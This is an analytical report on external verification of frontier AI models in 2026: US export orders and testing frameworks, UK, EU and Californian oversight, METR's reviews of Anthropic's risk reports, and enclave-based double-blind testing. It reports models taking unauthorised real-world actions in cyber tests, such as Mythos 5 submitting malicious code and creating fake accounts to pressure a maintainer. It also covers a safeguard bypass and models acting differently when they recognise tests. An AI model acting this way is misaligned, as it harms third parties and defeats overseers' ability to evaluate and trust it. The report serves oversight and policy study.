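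On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the security agencies a larger role. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to produce both a voluntary framework for early access and a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, decides which models cross it.

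Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and the two sides can choose those partners together. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come much earlier than the public release that press accounts often cite. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview for selected partners on 7 April but did not offer the public a model of that class until 9 June. Under the order's timetable, the government could have had access from early March.

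The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, and its threshold concerns only cyber capability. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

The NSA's judgement would do little to reassure a rival government. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) relays reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. The agency therefore has good reason to measure a model's abilities accurately, but also to keep the results from the countries it spies on. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not require them to publish any.

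### The export order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026) drew on his experience as a State Department legal adviser to discuss the "unprecedented" controls.

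The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic objected to both the government's procedure and its reasoning. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a source who said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model. Anthropic also argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases, because no company can yet make safeguards that can't be bypassed. It accepted that the government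 should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent procedure set out in law.

Anthropic maintained that the bypass had not unlocked anything unusual. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If those results are right, foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 could still get the ability described in Amazon's report from a Chinese model.

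But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, when it badly wanted the ban lifted. The government's public explanation is too vague to weigh against Anthropic's comparison. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick described two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

Pre-release testing did not prevent the dispute. Before launch, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. But the two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a narrower bypass was.

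Anthropic has since proposed scoring a bypass on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. A common scale would narrow a dispute over such a finding but not settle it, because an official who distrusted Anthropic's comparison might score the finding higher.

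### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Those American organisations regained Mythos 5 first even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The government seems to have cared about who used the models as well as how well the safeguards worked.

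Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's endorsement is more useful than Anthropic's own opinion, but the public learned of it from Anthropic, the company it favoured.

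*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives the terms in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

In its announcement, Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. The agencies could test those models and their safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff and a share of its computing power. The company had already worked with the government on such testing for nearly two years. But the new promises were only partly voluntary, because Anthropic made them at the end of an 18-day ban that the government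 could reimpose. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* makes the same point about the preview in the executive order, which is supposedly voluntary but which the government has shown it can command.

OpenAI also came under this pressure and, in late June, limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not "optimal". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

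### Rules that the public cannot read

The White House presented its framework to leading AI companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting accepted the arrangement, and describes the framework's contents using press reports and people familiar with it.

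By these accounts, the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but officials have not clearly defined either condition. It does not cover open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials.

Officials reportedly asked for models that are nearly ready to launch. That would reduce the problem UK AISI had in April, when it tested a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one partners were using. The 30-day maximum is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the European code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. During the review, the model would stay in a secure environment that logs all access, and the developer's own staff would have limited use of it. This would be a rare check on how companies use unreleased models internally, but it would end with the review.

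American critics disagreed about what was wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, feared an arbitrary de facto licensing system. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to take charge and co-sponsors a bill that would require this.

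Foreign governments have another reason to object to the secrecy. CAISI published its methods and detailed scores for DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models. But if the U.S. government reviews the next American model under the framework, Chinese officials may never learn which tests it used, what it found, or even whether the model crossed the threshold.

### Britain's access to American models

UK AISI has no legal power to demand access to a closed model, but developers have often given it extensive access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) notes that in September 2025 Anthropic described giving government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations unavailable to the public, and internal security information. The researchers' findings led the company to change its defences.

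The relationship came under strain in July 2026, when UK AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking challenges. The institute had switched off some safety filters and deliberately given the models access to the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and discovered that some of the models had acted against real people and organisations.

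The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, or about 21%. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and the institute found no real-world harm. Anthropic blamed weak security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some cyber tests by outside organisations.

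Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model before launch, and that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from it (TNW, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Comparable American organisations did get access, including METR (2026), which had the model for ten working days.

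UK AISI can also test models after release, but by then it is too late to change the safeguards that the first users receive. It also lost the chance to check a claim that bore directly on the July incident. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. UK AISI had caught Mythos 5 misbehaving, so it was well placed to test whether the new model had really improved.

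OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it on 3 September. A Cabinet Office spokesperson noted this in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* and added that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) identifies Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cyber capability. OpenAI was therefore willing to show a foreign government the model it considered its most dangerous in this field.

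### Why did Britain not get Mythos 5.1?

Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly at the time, and commentators offered their own explanations. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist and aligning with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more exclusions because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of testers could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech.

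The July incident suggests a different explanation, because Anthropic had already paused some outside cyber tests. The table lists the evidence for each explanation.

| Possible reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| American protectionism | Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI gave Britain GPT-6 Astra; Anthropic had let Britain test Mythos 5 after the June restrictions |
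| Caution after the July incident | It happened during UK AISI's own tests, five weeks before the launch | A pause in cyber tests would not explain withholding the model from other kinds of test |
| Britain's speech regulation | Byrne's opinion | The same regulation did not stop OpenAI |
| A single decision, not a policy | UK AISI has since tested Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic gave no reason that would rule out a repeat |

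TNW suggested that Anthropic's next major launch would show whether the exclusion was a one-off. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section of the system card on UK AISI's testing. The September decision therefore looks more like an interruption of British access than the end of it. But the section is in the card's alignment chapter, so it is not evidence that the institute has resumed pre-release cyber testing of Anthropic's models.

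The two organisations had also kept working together in the autumn, and on 23 October each published its own analysis of the July incident. AISI (2026) explains that the British institute had by then improved the isolation and monitoring of its tests, which removed one possible reason for Anthropic to hold back.

The episode divided people who care about outside testing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called it a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that a tester that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

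A tester that needs an invitation also has a reason to soften its findings. UK AISI has not obviously done so. It reported the actions of Mythos 5 in August, and in late September it published a test in which, it said, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks plant harmful code in software that other people rely on. But the institute lost access to an Anthropic model within a month of publishing an embarrassing report about the previous one. Even if the two events were unrelated, another country's testing body might take them as a warning.

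### The European Union's legal powers

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models placed on the European market, wherever their developers are based. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough, or if it needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union.

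The AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The request must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fine for refusing. The Act's timetable made such fines available from August 2026. They can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

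RUSI, a British defence think tank, sees the published legal basis for European requests as the main difference from Washington's approach, in which a classified threshold determines access. A developer that receives one knows which law it rests on and can challenge the request in court. Anthropic received a letter in June that did not explain the government's concern.

American law could still block a European request for access. If the AI Office had asked to use Mythos 5 in mid-June, Anthropic could not have let European officials do so without breaking the export order. The EU could have fined the company, but it could not have forced the US government to change the order. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch".

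The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how. Companies that sign the Code send the AI Office a confidential report on each such model, with the results of their risk assessments, their reasons for releasing the model and any reports from outside evaluators. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office can read material that never appears in a system card, but a government outside the EU cannot.

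The Code also asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but, as RUSI points out, does not define the phrase. One company might give evaluators an ordinary account for a week, with all the filters on. Another might give them a month with a version that has no safeguards and shows all its reasoning. Both companies could call the access appropriate, but only the second company's evaluators could estimate what the model could do at worst.

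Developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator, according to RUSI. Whatever it finds could become evidence in a case against them. UK AISI cannot fine anyone, which probably makes companies more willing to show it their weak points. A government that wants both candour and enforcement may therefore need separate bodies for testing and enforcement, with rules about what the testers may tell the enforcers.

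### What the European powers leave out

The Act does not apply to AI systems solely for military, defence or national security use. If a developer sells a model to the public and also to a defence ministry, the AI Office can examine the public model but not a system built only for the ministry. European law therefore gives outsiders no information about the systems that a rival's military would most want to understand.

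Restricted models are a harder case. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, so it could have argued that the model was not on the European market. But Fable 5.1 has the same weights and was generally available, which would give the AI Office a good argument for examining the underlying model.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to negotiate for access because the powers in Article 92 belong to the AI Office. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, and that the export order blocked that access within days. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, about three months after the model's release, according to TNW. By then Anthropic had replaced it with a better model, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. The agency's findings could still help Europeans repair their software,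 but they came too late to influence the release.

### California's public reports

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to publish a report by the time they release a new one, and a system card can serve as that report. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far they used outside evaluators. They must also publish and follow a safety framework.

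| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the main report | The AI Office, in confidence | Anyone |
| Access to the model for officials | The AI Office can demand it | None |
| Misleading information | Fine for misleading answers to the Commission, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation for materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
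| Main gap for a rival government | Excludes systems solely for military or national security use | Excludes risks from lawful activity of the US government |

SB 53 adds a penalty for lying, which Fearon's costless announcements lack, but the penalty is small. For a company with revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the share falls as the company grows. The damage to its reputation from a court case might hurt it more. The law also excuses false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception would probably cover Anthropic's inconsistent description of one risk in its June card.

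California's attorney general can sue over a false report but has no power under SB 53 to test the model. Evidence that a report is false would most likely come from inside the company, and the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations. Insiders also exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. An engineer in San Francisco who speaks up risks far less than a Soviet defector did, so relying on insiders may work better for AI companies.

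A foreign official can read a Californian report without asking permission, which is its main advantage over the confidential European one. But California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a developer could comply fully without mentioning that the NSA might use its model against the official's country.

SB 53's future depends partly on Congress. The law firm Pillsbury, writing about the June executive order, noted that New York had also passed laws on advanced models and that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. If Congress overrode the reporting rules without replacing them, American system cards would again be largely voluntary, except where European law required disclosure.

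## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A tester with access to a model can measure what it does, but usually cannot see the evidence a company used to decide that the model was safe. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, has seen some of Anthropic's. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR agreed that the risk was low but considered Anthropic's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment.

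### How a risk report differs from a system card

Anthropic writes a system card for a particular launch. In a risk report, it covers its models up to a set date, including some it uses only internally, and argues for a conclusion about how likely they are to contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the first, *Risk Report* (2026), in February. The August edition, also called *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long and covers three threats: misaligned models, models that automate AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

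The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August report, which covers the period to 15 July. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. A rival government would be very interested in unreleased models, but it would have to trust Anthropic to have listed all the important ones.

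In the report, Anthropic makes eight claims about misalignment, which together make the case that its models probably do not have dangerous goals, that they probably lack the hidden abilities they would need to pursue them, and that monitoring and other controls would probably stop a model that had such goals. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all its behaviour. If one did, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its controls would prevent a catastrophe.

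### What METR saw and who could change the text

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". They could compare the internal and public versions and judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but they could not search the company's records for evidence it had left out of both.

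Anthropic had the right to remove any part of the review or veto its publication, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after receiving the company's comments, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of their conclusions changed.

A company's power to veto publication gives reviewers one more reason to soften their criticism, even if the company never uses the veto. Readers also cannot know how many reviews a company has blocked. In this case the published criticism was severe, which makes it less likely that METR held back.

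Anthropic had more influence over METR's contribution to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. METR drafted a summary of its findings, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. The evaluation relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR did this work unpaid, so it had no fee to lose by criticising Anthropic, but it depended on the company for access.

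### The verdict

Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well.

METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so a "low" rating from those methods is only modestly reassuring.

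The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since examples of what monitors miss could help someone evade them. But anyone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

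The reason for a low risk rating affects how long the rating will last. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a model is able to cause one, tries to, and gets past the company's controls. Company A estimates the chances of these at 1%, 10% and 50%, which gives a risk of 0.05%. Company B has a much more capable model but better evidence about its goals, and estimates 50%, 0.2% and 50%, which also gives 0.05%. Both can honestly call the risk low. If each company then builds a model that is certainly able to cause a catastrophe, and the other chances stay the same, A's risk rises to 5% and B's to only 0.1%.

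According to METR, Anthropic was closer to company A. Its models were also improving quickly. METR published the review on 20 October, more than three months after the period it covered. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, and it released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A foreign official could not assume that the July rating applied to either model.

### An earlier conclusion that outran its evidence

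METR had already found this weakness in the February report. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

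Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This small mistake made the result look more reassuring, and it matters more in a small survey than in a large one. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before it could do all the work by itself. Anthropic had overlooked this in its argument.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of later evidence. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do the work in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated such a field. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right in February, but the company had not shown that it was. If Anthropic used the same kind of survey to assess a much stronger model, it could wrongly reach the same conclusion.

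### How an honest developer gets things wrong

All of these weaknesses can arise from honest mistakes. Anthropic's own disclosures contain some of the most informative examples, including its account of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests. The AI agent it used to search for relevant transcripts missed a set that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no others as serious.

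Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, because it had to prepare material for an outsider. States that file reports under the Biological Weapons Convention say they benefit in a similar way, because collecting the information shows them what their own laboratories are doing.

Safeguards can also cover less than their developer thinks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in the August report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats by contractors. The gap lasted eleven months, until April 2026. An outsider could have tested the filters on the public service during that time without discovering the gap.

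Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses other lapses in the same report, including that Anthropic ran unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and let its training process grade models on text that included their written reasoning. A model graded this way may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning poorer evidence of what the model is trying to do.

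### When a model recognises a test

A correctly run and accurately reported test can also mislead readers, because the model may behave differently when it recognises the test. Tests often differ from real work in ways a model can learn to notice, such as invented company names or an unusually convenient chance to misbehave.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of a developer's tests, it will misbehave in 5% of the remaining 20%, or 1% of all tests. The developer will honestly report a rate of 1%, while customers experience a rate of 5%. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make the developer's estimate more precise, but wouldn't close the gap.

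This was METR's main disagreement with a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed in March. In the August risk report, Anthropic itself lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Test results could also exaggerate how badly a model behaves in ordinary use, because a model that believes it is in an exercise may attack a system that it would leave alone if it knew the system was real. If that belief is mistaken, the attack causes real harm. In the four cybersecurity incidents, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

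OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployments, and auditors who actively look for misbehaviour. Monitoring real work reduces the problem because the model has less reason to suspect a test. But outsiders do not have the records they would need to repeat this monitoring, so the evidence least affected by the problem is often the hardest for them to check.

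### More access, but less to publish

METR's access to Anthropic has varied between reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. For the March 2026 review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

On 15 October 2026, five days before the misalignment review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun to receive access similar to that of employees. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six-member team gets company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the team's risk analysis. The reviewers of the misalignment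 section did not work under these terms.

On 5 November, METR published the results of a high-access assessment in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

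The table compares the five reviews.

| Review | METR's evidence | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, written answers, interviews | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other material | The model's recognition of tests may have weakened the results |
| May 2026, automated research | Report and some non-public material | Agreed with the conclusion; evidence inadequate |
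| October 2026, misalignment | Internal report only | Agreed, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| November 2026, automated research | Private report and extensive internal data | Agreed that the risk was low; a warning threshold may have been crossed |

The November work shows why an outsider's access to private evidence can change a conclusion. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was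 defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public could not see it. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

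METR had seen little material for its October review, and readers lost nothing to redaction. For the November review it had seen far more, but readers had to take more of its reasoning on trust. This is a serious limitation because METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts could have read the same material and reached a different conclusion.

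Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions themselves and tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, concedes that confidentiality and limited time make full disclosure impossible. For example, METR's report on an incident involving Hugging Face described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

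### The case for standing audits

A single review goes out of date quickly and covers only what the company and the reviewer have agreed to examine. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose auditing whole companies, and continuing to do so as their models and practices change. Auditors would check a company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

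The proposal combines periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with reviews after a major release or serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover what changes fastest. Each finding would include its assumptions and lapse when they stopped being true. METR's October finding relied on the limited capabilities of Anthropic's July models, so under this scheme it would have included that condition and lapsed once Anthropic had a much stronger model.

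Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest, which matches current best practice, as a starting point for advanced AI in general. They say leading developers should soon reach the second, at which auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. METR's misalignment review would not meet that standard because it relied entirely on a document that Anthropic wrote, though the high-access assessment in November came closer.

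The paper also recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving to or from a company they audit. It proposes standard contracts, which would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and a separate body to supervise the auditors. Governments could encourage this by requiring audits of AI they buy for defence or health care. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that do evaluations, so they would benefit if demand for audits grew.

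METR (2026) likewise prefers periodic assessments of a whole company to checks of a single model at its release. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for weeks before the company announced it, and the worst incidents occurred in that period. A check at the public launch would have come too late to prevent them.

Cotra thinks it is too early to audit companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. An accountant can check a company's reported cash against its bank statements, but an AI auditor has no equivalent record of a model's intentions. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, which companies and scientists could later use to develop standards.

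The two approaches suit different claims. An auditor can already check whether the filters ran on contractors' chats or whether Anthropic counted its survey answers correctly. Researchers are still working out how to tell whether a model hides dangerous goals from its developers, and an auditor's certificate would not settle that question.

### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and, unlike bank supervisors, keeps its authority only as long as the company it evaluates allows.

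Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited, and Gyges thinks METR staff who deal with Anthropic would often have one by a similar standard.

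Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. That rule addresses financial conflicts but not friendships or shared views about which risks matter. Anthropic also chooses the evaluators. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

METR's record is the best reply to these criticisms. It has repeatedly said in public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and it published the finding that a warning threshold might have been crossed. A captured reviewer would have had little reason to do either. But each time METR has judged the level of risk in these reports, it has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. Its independence will face a harder test if it ever believes a valuable model is too dangerous to use.

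### A reviewer from the developer's own country

A Chinese official would have further doubts because METR and Anthropic are both American, work in the San Francisco Bay Area, and must obey American law. The official could suspect that METR would keep quiet about a capability that the US government wanted to hide, and could not rule this out by reading a redacted report.

Using foreign reviewers would be complicated. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, an American biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm headquartered in Dublin, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. But the American export order of June 2026 barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A foreign auditor inside the company would have lost access to both models that day, possibly in the middle of a review.

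The official would also want to know whether the American government would use Anthropic's models against China. METR instead examined misalignment, the risk that the models might act against their developers' wishes, which could affect every country. Even a perfectly trustworthy review of that risk would not address the official's concern.

Some of METR's findings could make a rival more anxious. If AI is roughly doubling the speed of Anthropic's research, a Chinese planner might conclude that the American lead is about to grow. The planner would want to see the evidence, but Anthropic redacted it because it could help competitors.

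A foreign government can believe criticism more easily than reassurance, because an American reviewer has no obvious national motive to exaggerate the weaknesses of an American company's monitoring. With published methods, Chinese scientists could also apply METR's tests to Chinese models and find out whether the tests work without trusting METR's judgement of Claude, though they would still have to trust METR's account of what it saw inside Anthropic.

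## Google's double-blind evaluation and checks built into hardware

Readers of METR's reviews have to trust METR's staff, who saw evidence that Anthropic kept from everyone else. In August 2026 Google announced a test that replaced some of this trust in people with trust in hardware. Two outside organisations put secret questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed Google model, without seeing its weights. Google was not supposed to see the questions or the answers.

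One tester was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Miles Brundage works. Its unpublished questions came from MLCommons, a consortium that makes benchmarks, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The other tester was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

### Why both sides have secrets

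A tester who uses a closed model's ordinary interface sends every question to the developer. The developer may promise not to keep the questions, but they can still end up in a later model's training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and others that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

CAISI avoided this problem with DeepSeek V4 by running the model on hardware it had rented. To allow the same for a closed model, the developer would have to hand over the weights, and Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has done this for a leading model to protect a benchmark.

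Governments have more to protect than the benchmark itself, because a set of questions about nerve agents could reveal what a country's experts know and what they fear. If the developer could not read the questions, a government might be willing to ask more revealing ones.

### How the test worked

The test took place in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software that coordinated the two sides. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in roughly these steps:

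1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it. The pilot used Google's own cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI models.
2. Both parties request an attestation, a cryptographic statement of which software the enclave is running. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short code that changes if the software changes. It signs the hashes with a key that depends on secrets built into the chip. Each party compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
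3. The developer uploads the model's weights and the code that runs it. The tester uploads the questions and any code of its own. Both use encrypted connections.
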